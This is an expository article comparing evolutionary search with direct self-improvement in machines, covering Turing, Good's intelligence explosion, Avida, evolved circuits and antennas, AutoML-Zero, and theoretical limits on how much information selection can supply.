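# Evolutionary search and direct self-improvement in artificial systems

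## Two ways a machine can get better

Machines and the programs that run on them can improve in two ways. In evolutionary search, a process makes variants of candidate designs, tests them, and makes further variants from the ones it keeps. Nobody has to know why a variant works. In direct self-improvement, a system changes its own design based on its analysis of what the change will do. Engineers have used evolutionary search since the 1960s. There were few working examples of direct self-improvement until programs could read and write code competently, and many of the systems of 2025 and 2026 combine both methods.

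The contrast is older than either line of work. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked how anyone could write a program that would pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed a "child machine", a fairly simple program that a teacher could then educate. He didn't expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, then build another and compare.

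Turing compared this to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He gave two reasons to hope that the experimenter would be faster than evolution. First, survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. Second, the experimenter is not limited to random mutations. "If he can trace a cause for some weakness", Turing wrote, he can probably think of the kind of mutation that will improve it.

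In that passage a person does the diagnosing, but seven pages earlier in the same paper Turing suggested that a machine could do it. He wrote that a machine could help write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and that it could modify its programs after observing the results of its own behaviour. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

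Turing also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is hard to reconcile with his other two remarks. If he was right, tracing a weakness to its cause will be hardest in machines that learned most of what they do, a description that fits present-day neural networks fairly well.

### The evolutionary loop

Suppose a delivery firm wants a short route for a van with thirty stops. The van could visit them in about 2.65 × 10³² orders, far too many to check.

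An evolutionary search begins with a population of candidates, such as a hundred random orders of the thirty stops. A variation operator turns existing candidates into new ones. A mutation might swap two stops, and a recombination might take the first twelve stops from one parent and visit the rest in the other parent's order. The evaluator, also called the fitness function, then scores every candidate, in this case by adding up the kilometres. In the selection step, the shorter routes become parents of the next generation and the longer ones drop out. The cycle repeats until some route is short enough or the search reaches its computing limit.

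Inheritance lets improvements accumulate as the cycle repeats. A child keeps most of its parent's order, so an efficient run of stops through the old town survives into the next generation, where another change can build on it. Without inheritance, the firm would draw a new random route each time and learn nothing from the previous ones.

Turing also defended the randomness. He treated learning as a search for a behaviour that would satisfy the teacher. Where many behaviours would do, he thought random choice was better than trying the possibilities in order, because an orderly search may first have to go through an enormous block that contains no solution. He added that evolution cannot search in order, because it has no way to keep track of the genetic combinations it has already tried.

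Nothing in the loop refers to streets or traffic, so the same procedure could search for factory schedules if given a different evaluator and a different kind of candidate. But whoever sets up the search builds in a good deal of knowledge by deciding what a candidate looks like, which mutations are possible and what the score rewards. Some of that knowledge is necessary because, according to the "no free lunch" theorem, all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that beats the others on one kind of problem must therefore be exploiting something particular to that kind.

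The score in particular needs careful design. Suppose the goal is to flatten the peaks in a factory's power consumption. If the evaluator measures only the highest peak, a schedule that removes four out of five equal peaks earns no credit, so the search can't build on it. An evaluator that measures how often and for how long consumption exceeds a set limit rewards that partial progress.

One general guarantee is that the best score can never fall if the best candidate always survives into the next generation and the evaluator always gives the same candidate the same score. The general proof that such a search converges does not establish how fast the score will rise. In most real applications, evaluating candidates uses most of the resources the method needs.

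### The loop of direct self-improvement

Now suppose the firm's route planner is a program that can examine itself. It inspects its own code and the record of past deliveries, and finds that vans run late every Tuesday because it treats the bridge by the market as open all week, although the bridge closes on Tuesdays for the market. It changes the part of its code that reads the map, and adopts the change because its analysis implies that routes planned with the right closing times will be faster.

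Inspection, change and adoption all have rough counterparts in the evolutionary loop, but diagnosis has none. It needs more information than a score provides. The firm can learn from a total of kilometres that a route is bad, while a log of late arrivals can show where the problem is. Turing observed that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments passes on no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted the child machine to take instructions in a language as well.

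The diagnosis can also be wrong. The vans may be late on Tuesdays because of roadworks near the depot, not because of the bridge. A system that adopts changes purely on its own analysis would then keep a useless or harmful edit. The most demanding solution is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward.

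Self-improvement in this sense requires more than learning. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe it as the capacity to inspect, evaluate and deliberately modify one's own "optimization mechanisms and operational logic". They exclude Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program because its learning rule stayed fixed, even though feedback from its games changed how it later played. By that standard the route planner is a borderline case, because it repaired its own code but became no better at diagnosing faults. Self-improvement is recursive when each change can also make the system better at making the next one.

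The classic argument for taking that possibility seriously comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

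The first step of this argument is fairly strong. If people managed to design the machine, and the machine is a much better designer than people are, then it should be able to design something better than itself. But an explosion needs more than one step, and each generation has to gain enough design ability to make up for the next improvement, which may be harder to find. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow but gave no argument on this point. His forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century was wrong.

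In the best-known argument for self-improving machines, Good also left open how the machine would find its better designs. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A machine that bred thousands of variants and kept the best would satisfy his argument as well as one that reasoned its way to each improvement. He expected people to design the first machine by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. He also proposed that its artificial synapses should learn by small random "mutations" in strength, upward after successful use and downward after disuse.

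### Three questions for placing a system

Most current attempts at either route are built around a language model. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose or code on request. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent, able to pursue a goal over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists tools such as memory and web browsers as examples, along with the code that connects them to the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, such as several hundred programming problems with automatic tests, used to compare systems.

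Ren and colleagues write an agent at time *t* as a pair, *A*ₜ = (*θ*ₜ, *Σ*ₜ), where *θ* is the weights and *Σ* is the scaffold (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). An agent can improve through changes to either. Changing *θ* requires more training, which is slow and expensive and affects everything the agent does. Changing *Σ* means editing text and code around a model whose weights are frozen, which is usually quicker and easier to undo. Either kind of change must outlast the task at hand to count as self-improvement, so notes that an agent makes during a job and then discards do not qualify.

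To place a system between evolutionary search and direct self-improvement, it helps to ask who or what proposes a change, what determines whether the change is kept, and whether the proposer itself changes.

In a genetic algorithm, the textbook form of evolutionary search, random mutation and recombination generate candidates, which are then selected by score. The process that generates them stays the same. After a thousand generations the routes are shorter, but the next swap of two stops is still as random as the first.

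A human engineering team is harder to place. The engineers propose changes based on some theory of what is wrong, which puts them close to Turing's experimenter. Calculations, prototypes, colleagues and budgets all affect which changes they keep. The engineers learn from the work and acquire better tools, but nobody redesigns them. This begins to change when the team's product can do engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its language model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. People still chose which problems to work on, and that choice had become a bottleneck. A better Claude can now help build the next Claude, so part of the proposer does change in this team.

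A coding agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. A language model reads the agent's scaffold and the records of tasks the agent failed, then suggests an edit, such as a better tool for searching long files. This step resembles diagnosis, but selection usually depends on a benchmark score, as in a genetic algorithm. Each edit changes only part of the system that writes the next one, because the agent gains the new search tool but keeps the same language model. Only experiments can show whether a scaffold that is better for fixing other people's programs is also better for improving scaffolds.

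Such systems often rely on mechanical checks. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) contains a census of 45 self-improving agent systems from papers that appeared between 2022 and August 2026. In 31 of them, the feedback that guides improvement comes from something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The other 14 have no answer key and depend on a reward from the environment or a practical outcome.

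The names that researchers give their systems are little help in answering the third question. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) collected 114 studies in which researchers ran a loop that uses an AI system's outputs, evaluations or experience to propose and retain changes, and claimed an improvement. In 90 of them, the researchers called their system recursive self-improvement. But a loop can meet the paper's inclusion criteria even if its proposer never changes.

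All three answers come in degrees, so the two routes are better thought of as the ends of a range. Mutations that an engineer has biased towards promising places, and edits by a language model that has read the error log, fall between a blind swap and a change that follows from a full theory of the system. A score that a human reviewer can overrule falls between a bare score and a proof. Even the proposer can improve a little without any part of the system analysing why. In evolution strategies, a family of methods that Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers developed in the 1960s and 1970s, the typical size of a mutation adapts during the search along with the candidates.

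A system can also combine diagnosis with trial. Turing's experimenter chooses the mutation by diagnosis but still has to try the new machine to "see if it is better or worse". The coding agent does the same.

Chen and colleagues also separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also modifies the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind, typically with an automatic signal and people who audit the results. A system near the evolutionary end must be able to run a great many trials against a test that measures something useful. A system near the direct self-improvement end needs an accurate account of its own workings, and a machine that learned its behaviour from examples may have no better account of that behaviour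 than Turing's teacher would.

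## What random variation and selection have built

One of the first attempts to improve computer programs by trial and selection did poorly. In 1958 R. M. Friedberg described a procedure that tries many programs and, for each location in the program, favours the instruction most often associated with success. To test it, he simulated an imaginary computer, "Herman", on an IBM 704, along with a "teacher" that checked Herman's answers and a "learner" that changed its program. Friedberg reported only "limited success", although his tasks were about the simplest he could think of. According to one estimate from the time, a task that combined two of them would have taken several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing.

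The estimate is so high because probabilities multiply. Suppose a random program has one chance in 300,000 of doing the first half of a job and the same chance of doing the second. Its chance of doing both is one in 90 billion. A search can do much better by finding one half and keeping it while it looks for the other, but only if a program that does half the job scores higher than one that does none of it.

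The instructions in Herman's programs also depended on one another. Changing a single instruction in such a program tends to either break it or leave its answer unchanged, so it is hard to tell from the score which direction is promising. An instruction that works well beside one neighbour may be useless beside another, so its past success is a poor guide. Random variation works better where small changes often have small effects and intermediate forms score higher than their predecessors.

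Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, made programs less fragile. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction gives the numerical address of its destination, so one inserted instruction can send many jumps to the wrong place. In Tierra, a jump leads to a matching pattern of instructions, so it still works if the code shifts. Ray started with one program that could copy itself within a block of memory. The operating system divided processor time among the copies and flipped random bits in their code. When the memory filled up, a "reaper" removed some of them.

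Tierra had no score apart from survival, so a program did well if it left many copies. Shorter programs spread because they took less time to copy. Some programs evolved into parasites, which had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours'. Variants kept appearing, but the programs eventually stopped gaining new kinds of ability, probably because selection rewarded only copying. A program that acquired the beginnings of another skill became longer and slower to copy, with no benefit to offset the delay. Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, found that Tierra's populations adapted in sudden jumps, at a rate that depended on the mutation rate and population size. Adjusting those settings may bring the next jump sooner, but it can't make a useless intermediate form help a program leave more copies.

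According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida in 1993, a system in which self-copying programs could earn extra processor time by doing calculations. Ten years later, researchers used it to run the clearest test of how much rewarding intermediate steps matters.

### Avida and the logic function EQU

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied how evolution could produce something that needs many parts working together. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs, each 50 instructions long. Fifteen of the instructions let the program copy itself efficiently, and the other 35 did nothing. At the starting length, copying introduced an average of 0.225 mutations. Most mutations replaced one instruction with another at random, and the rest inserted or deleted instructions.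 The programs occupied a grid, and each new program replaced either its parent or one of its neighbours.

The programs received pairs of 32-bit strings as input and could earn extra energy, meaning the right to execute more instructions, by outputting the correct result of a logic function. An output with even one wrong bit earned nothing for that function. The hardest function, EQU, gives a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions, "nand", performs any logic, and EQU takes at least five uses of it, coordinated with instructions that move data in and out. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

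Programs also received extra energy for performing eight simpler functions. The two easiest, NOT and NAND, each doubled the rate at which a program received energy. The reward rose with the number of "nand" operations a function requires, up to a factor of 32 for EQU. No single mutation in the ancestor could produce even the easiest function.

The researchers ran the experiment with three kinds of reward scheme. Each population evolved for the same length of time, equivalent to nearly 16,000 generations of the original program.

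| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The last row is the control. Its populations tested more genotypes on average than those in the first row, about 21.5 million against 12.2 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. Still more trials would not obviously have produced EQU, since there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of length 50 alone. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection could not preserve the parts from which EQU could later be assembled.

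The middle row covers 36 schemes, each of which left out one or two of the simpler functions. Under every scheme, at least one of the ten populations evolved EQU, so no single function or pair of functions was indispensable. The fall from 46% to 34% could be due to chance. The successful populations also reached EQU by very different routes. Their lineages took between 51 and 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle.

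Avida records every birth, so Lenski and colleagues could trace a successful lineage back to its ancestor and undo individual mutations to see what each had contributed. In the lineage they studied most closely, EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect, and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful ones did little damage, but step 110 destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs in the population ever had that genotype. The next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed step 110 in the first program that could perform EQU, it lost that ability.

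Lenski and colleagues checked the same point in all 23 lineages. In five of them, the mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU had been harmful when it appeared. Reversing it eliminated EQU in three of the five. The damaged parents in those three lineages were stepping stones, meaning candidates that score modestly but lead to better descendants. They survived long enough to reproduce because Avida does not immediately remove less fit programs. A less fit program copies itself more slowly, but it may still leave a descendant before a neighbour's offspring replaces it. A rule that discarded every candidate worse than its parent would have cut off all three lineages one step before EQU.

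The last mutation also added less than it seemed to, because EQU was mostly a new combination of old parts. The first EQU program in the closely studied lineage had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Twenty-seven of the 35 had evolved since the ancestor, and all but one of these were in place before any program in the lineage could perform EQU. In 20 of the 23 lineages, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler function that the parent could perform.

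Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a target that could be built from useful simpler functions. They replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer for biology, because the question was whether complex features can arise when simpler ones are useful. An engineer using the method has a harder problem, because someone has to supply the useful simpler functions. The Avida researchers didn't need to know how EQU would evolve, or even which steps would lead to it, but they knew enough about EQU to list eight easier tasks built from the same operation and to give larger rewards for the harder ones.

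Some of that pressure can come from other programs. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a later Avida study, added parasites. A host in the study takes up resources by performing a logic function, and a parasite that performs the same function can infect it and take some of its processor time. A host can then benefit from performing a function that the parasites around it do not yet perform.

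### Evolved circuits, antennas and bodies

Engineers and artists were meanwhile applying selection to physical designs, which can often be scored finely enough to detect very small improvements. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip that could be rewired by software. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of 100 cells in one corner of the chip did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals the circuit had to tell apart, and many people thought the task impossible.

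Thompson began with 50 random strings. The best circuit in each generation survived unchanged, and the rest of the next generation came from recombination and an average of 2.7 mutations per string. The search ran for about 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks, with roughly 250,000 tests at five seconds each. The best of the original 50 circuits gave a constant five volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the best circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100.

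Whether this worked depended on how Thompson scored the circuits. His earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was a logical 0 or 1, failed. The successful version measured the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, so a circuit that responded to them even slightly differently got some credit. He also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that copied its input to its output received zero. Otherwise, small measurement effects caused the search to get stuck on that useless design.

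The finished circuit depended on only 32 cells. Several of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they acted through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Human designers normally prevent such interactions because they make a circuit too hard to analyse, but the search did not rely on analysis, so it could use any physical behaviour of the chip.

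That freedom made the design fragile. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

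Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) used evolutionary search to design an antenna for a NASA space mission, so it had to work outside the laboratory. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* describes a search that varied a population of 200 short programs, with instructions such as "add a wire of this length" and "rotate by this angle". Each program built one arm, and the antenna consisted of four copies of that arm. A simulator scored each design on its signal strength in many directions and on how well it matched its transmission line. To allow for imprecise manufacturing, the researchers tested each design several times with small random errors in the angles and wire thicknesses, and kept its worst score. The best design was a bent, organic-looking wire structure that met every requirement. The researchers thought expert designers would be unlikely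 to produce it.

Then the mission's orbit changed, and the antenna no longer suited it. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the team switched to a single unbranched arm, revised the scoring and had a new design in less than a month. The new antenna became the first computer-evolved hardware in space on 22 March 2006. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, two of the new antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two that a contractor had designed conventionally. The first evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the contractor's took five.

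These figures are good evidence that the method was practical, but weaker evidence that evolution was the best way to search, since Lohn and colleagues did not compare it with any other search method. The contractor had also aimed for especially strong signals at low angles, which the mission managers wanted but the formal requirements did not include. Antenna experts had chosen the basic type of antenna before the search began.

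In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures by varying both their bodies, which were made of jointed blocks, and the networks that controlled their muscles. He scored them in separate runs on swimming speed, walking speed, jumping height or the ability to follow a light. A typical population had 300 creatures, of which the best fifth survived each generation. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, so it produced at most about 30,000 creatures at that population size. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. Some of the swimmers had flippers, and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures crawled like inchworms, while others wagged an appendage in the air and rocked themselves forward.

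Sims did not design these bodies, but his way of describing them made good ones easier for evolution to find. Each creature's genes were instructions for growing it, and they could reuse a part many times along with its control circuit. One mutation could therefore change every segment of a snake at once, whereas a block-by-block description would have needed a separate mutation for each. Scoring creatures by distance travelled also helped, because any movement raised a creature's score. Sims had to keep the simulated physics accurate, because the creatures would exploit any error that gave them free energy. Other groups later reproduced his results on ordinary PCs and in some cases extended them, according to *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* (2001).

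### AutoML-Zero and the evolution of learning algorithms

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) returned to Friedberg's ambition of evolving programs that learn, with vastly more computing power. Each program had one part to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. The programs were built from 65 mathematical operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school. Mutations inserted or removed an instruction, changed one of its arguments, or replaced a whole part with random instructions. In each cycle, the search picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them, mutated the copy, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

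Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even when the researchers restricted the search to the operations and program lengths that a known solution needs, only about one random program in ten million matched a standard method for fitting a straight-line relationship. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling on that problem. Its advantage grew on harder problems, and on data with a nonlinear pattern random sampling found no solution. Real and colleagues attribute the difference to intermediate programs that evolution can build on.

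The best-known result is that evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. The researchers helped the search considerably by generating the data with other small neural networks and allowing only the operations that such networks need. When the evaluator used a single task, the winning program had the right weights written into it and learned nothing. With many tasks, such as 100, each needed different weights, so no fixed set worked for all of them and the search produced code that learned the weights.

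A second study removed most of this help. It began with empty programs and scored them on how well they told apart pairs of image categories, such as two kinds of object in small photographs. One experiment used 10,000 processes. If each ran at the stated minimum of 2,000 programs per second for the usual five days, together they tested more than eight trillion programs, over 30 million times as many trials as Thompson's circuit needed. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program did better than a simple hand-designed neural network on pairs of categories that the search had not used.

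The researchers then took the best program, tuned its numerical constants and tested it on full-size images. It was right 84.06% of the time, against 82.22% for the hand-designed network, which was tuned with the same total amount of computing. The margin is small, and the network was basic even by the standards of 2020. The program is more interesting for its techniques, which included adding noise to its inputs, scaling each learning step to a standard size and making predictions with weights accumulated over the whole of training. People had already developed similar versions of all three, and the researchers confirmed that each one helped by removing them in turn.

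Evolution also adapted programs to the amount of training they received. Real and colleagues started the search from a working neural network and ran it 30 times with very little training time. In all 30 runs, the evolved network took smaller learning steps as training went on, a well-known human technique. With ten times as many passes through the data, this happened in only 3 of 30 runs.

People had to work out how the evolved programs worked by stripping out redundant code, looking for patterns that recurred in separate runs and testing what each one did. Some constants worked only by coincidence on the tasks used in the search, and the researchers had to find and replace them by hand before the program would work well on other tasks. The programs also had no loops or reusable functions, so a network with several layers could evolve only if the search discovered each layer separately.

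## How much each trial teaches: the limits of selection

Suppose a searcher must find a hidden string of 100 bits, and the only feedback on each guess is the number of correct bits. A searcher who ignores the feedback and guesses whole strings at random will need about 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Mutation with selection does far better. The search starts with a random string, which will have about 50 bits right. Each trial copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with a probability of 1 in 100, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. When *k* bits are still wrong, the chance that a mutation corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is about *k*/(100*e*), where *e* is about 2.718. At the start, one trial in five or six does this. The last wrong bit takes about 270 trials, because most mutations either miss it or also flip a correct bit. Adding up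 the waiting times for a string of *n* bits gives roughly *e* · *n* · ln *n*, or 1,250 trials for 100 bits. A more exact calculation gives a little over 1,000.

Flipping the bits one at a time takes 101 trials, one to score the starting string and one for each bit to see whether the score goes up or down. A gradient gives the answer in a single step. It lists the rate at which the score would change with a slight change to each part of the candidate. If the bits could take values between 0 and 1, the rate would be positive wherever the hidden bit is a 1 and negative wherever it is a 0, so the signs would reveal the string. But calculating a gradient requires the formula for the score, and here anyone who had the formula could read the hidden string from it. Gradients are more useful when the formula is known but the best candidate is not, as in training a neural network.

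The hidden string contains 100 bits of information, so identifying it takes 100 yes-or-no answers. Flipping the bits in turn gives one such answer per trial. Mutation with selection also gives a yes or a no each time, depending on whether the copy is good enough to keep. But late in the search the answer is nearly always predictable, so the average trial yields only about a tenth of a bit.

If a guess instead earns 1 when all 100 bits are right and 0 otherwise, a string with 99 correct bits scores the same as one with none. Selection can't favor strings that are closer to the target, so mutations accumulate at random and the search again needs something like 2¹⁰⁰ trials. Flipping single bits doesn't show which ones are wrong either, and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

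A score between these extremes might give one point for each correct block of ten bits. Each block has 1,024 possible settings, so solving the blocks one at a time would take at most about 10,000 trials. The difficulty depends mainly on how many bits must be correct together before the score rises. Avida's populations faced the same problem when only EQU earned energy.

### Bits per generation

Biologists have long asked how much information natural selection can add to a species in one generation. According to one argument, if one offspring in eight survives, selection has halved the possibilities three times. It therefore supplies at most log₂(8) = 3 bits, shared among all the traits under selection.

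*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a bound of this kind that Worden first published in 1995. He measures information by how narrowly selection has specified the traits of a whole species. A population that starts with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members and ends up entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit. Worden argues that if a mating pair has *N* offspring on average, the species gains less than about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation in the long run. With sixteen offspring per pair, the limit is the 3 bits above. He grants that his proof is not rigorous, but he believes the limit also holds for sexual reproduction.

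In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to derive a limit on the useful size of a genome from this speed limit. He estimated selection among mammals at roughly one bit per generation and copying errors at one per 10⁸ DNA bases. In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying introduces them, so each one eventually causes a death or a failure to reproduce. Yudkowsky concluded that mammals could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes, although the human genome has three billion bases.

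Yudkowsky then wrote a short simulation to check the argument, but it did not produce the expected limit. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation but continued to believe that evolution has some speed limit.

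According to Yudkowsky's later summary of the discussion, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, the mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. If genomes carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average and mating is random, the number typically varies by about √10,000 = 100 between individuals. If the half with the most mutations fail to reproduce, the survivors carry about 80 fewer than the previous average. Selection can then keep up with about 80 new mutations per genome in each generation, rather than the one that the mistaken assumption would allow.

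The physicist David MacKay had reached a similar result in 1999, using a model in which fitness is the number of good bits in a genome of *G* bits. In the abstract, which Worden quotes, MacKay reports that a population gains up to about 1 bit per generation from mutation alone, but on the order of √*G* bits per generation with recombination.

In the 100-bit string example, a large random population averages 50 correct bits, with a standard deviation of 5. The better half averages 54. If each child mixes the bits of two parents, the children vary almost as much as the previous generation did, so the next round of selection can add nearly four more correct bits. Without recombination, each child is almost a copy of one parent, so the variation soon shrinks to what new mutations supply, and each round of selection adds less.

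Correct bits are not quite the same as information, because a population with 54% of its bits right leans only slightly towards the target. Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* gives a formula for converting one into the other. When a fraction *p* of *L* bits are correct and *p* is close to one half, the information is about 2.9 × *L* × (*p* − ½)² bits. By this measure, the first round of selection in the example gains about half a bit, the second 1.4 bits and the third 2.3. Half the offspring die in each round, so Worden's limit would be one bit per generation, which this model exceeds in the second generation.

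Watkins derived the formula by imagining a geneticist who can send messages from prison only by selectively breeding fruit flies. The longest message she can reliably send measures how much information selection can maintain in a genome despite mutation. At a mutation rate of one in a thousand, his equations give about 690 bits for a short genome that selection keeps free of errors, and about 115,000 bits for a very long genome with recombination. In the long genome, selection determines each position only weakly and spreads the message over very many positions, much like an error-correcting code.

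A more general bound resolves most of the disagreement. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) define information as how much the populations that selection tends to produce differ from those that chance alone would produce. They prove that this information can grow by at most *kNC* bits per generation, where *N* is the population size, *k* is the number of parents selected for each child, and *C* measures how unevenly individuals reproduce. If one in eight individuals survives and the survivors reproduce equally, *C* is 3 bits, which equals the original limit, so the new limit is about *N* times higher.

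The extra factor arises because selection acts separately each time it fills a place in the next generation. If selection acts strongly on a single gene, it favours the same variant every time, and the population gains only about one bit per unit of *C*, as in the older bounds. If it acts weakly on each of many genes, it can favour different variants each time, and the gain can approach *N* bits per unit. Hledík and colleagues calculate that under modest selection a population of 10,000 could in theory accumulate 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of the most the human genome could hold. They think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and some later reversed.

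Worden rejects MacKay's model because it adds up the effects of separate genes. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes, so improving the others can't make up for a missing one. This is a good reason not to apply the √*G* rate everywhere, but it doesn't show that a limit of a few bits is universal. According to Hledík and colleagues, genetic studies commonly find traits that depend on many genes of small effect, and selection on such traits is close to the favourable case.

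For search on a computer, though, the speed per generation can be misleading. Even with recombination and ideal mixing, a population of 200 strings would need about 20 generations, or some 4,000 trials, to get all 100 bits right. That is several times as many trials as the single mutating string needed. Hledík and colleagues note that the number of evaluations often determines how much computation a genetic algorithm needs, and that this number grows with the population size *N* just as their bound does. If the better half of a population supplies both parents of every child, the bound is two bits per trial, whatever the population size.

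These limits do not determine how complicated the final design can be. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a program whose author chooses only *K* of its bits, while the rest arise at random or follow from earlier bits. Far more than *K* bits of the finished program may affect what it does. Selection that supplies only a little information can have large effects when it acts on material that already has a lot of structure.

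### Valiant's evolvability

In 2007 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of which abilities selection can produce in a realistic amount of time. An organism has a function *r* that takes *n* yes-or-no facts about its surroundings and produces one of two responses, +1 or −1. An ideal function *f* gives the best response in every situation. The organism's performance is the average of *f*(*x*) · *r*(*x*) over the situations *x* it meets, which is 1 if it always gives the best response and 0 if it does only as well as a coin toss.

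In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of *r*, and a limited number of experiences gives a rough estimate of each one's performance. If any variants beat the current function by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, one that performs about equally well does. A class of functions is evolvable if, for every ideal function in the class and from any starting point, this process gets close to perfect performance with high probability. The numbers of generations, variants and experiences may grow only as a fixed power of *n* and of the accuracy demanded, so growth as *n*³ is allowed but growth as 2ⁿ is not.

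Valiant showed that some useful classes of rules are evolvable. For example, rules such as "respond if chemicals 3, 7 and 12 are all present" are evolvable if all combinations of chemicals are equally common. But Vitaly Feldman later proved that these rules are not evolvable if the process has to work for every possible distribution of situations.

Feldman had already shown in 2008 that Valiant's evolvability is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. A learner using these queries can only propose a function and be told approximately how well its outputs correlate with the right answers on average, whereas an ordinary learner sees individual examples with their answers. The equivalence means that anything that can be learned efficiently with these queries can also be learned efficiently by some evolutionary process, and vice versa. However, the proof constructs a mutation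 operator to imitate the learner, and an operator found in nature or in a real program is not guaranteed to suit the task as well.

Parity functions are the standard example of functions out of reach of selection. A parity function's output depends on whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of its *n* inputs is odd or even. If all inputs are equally likely, any two different parity functions agree exactly half the time, so a candidate with the wrong subset scores no better than a coin toss, even if the subset is wrong by only one input. This is the same problem as the all-or-nothing string, with the secret subset as the hidden string.

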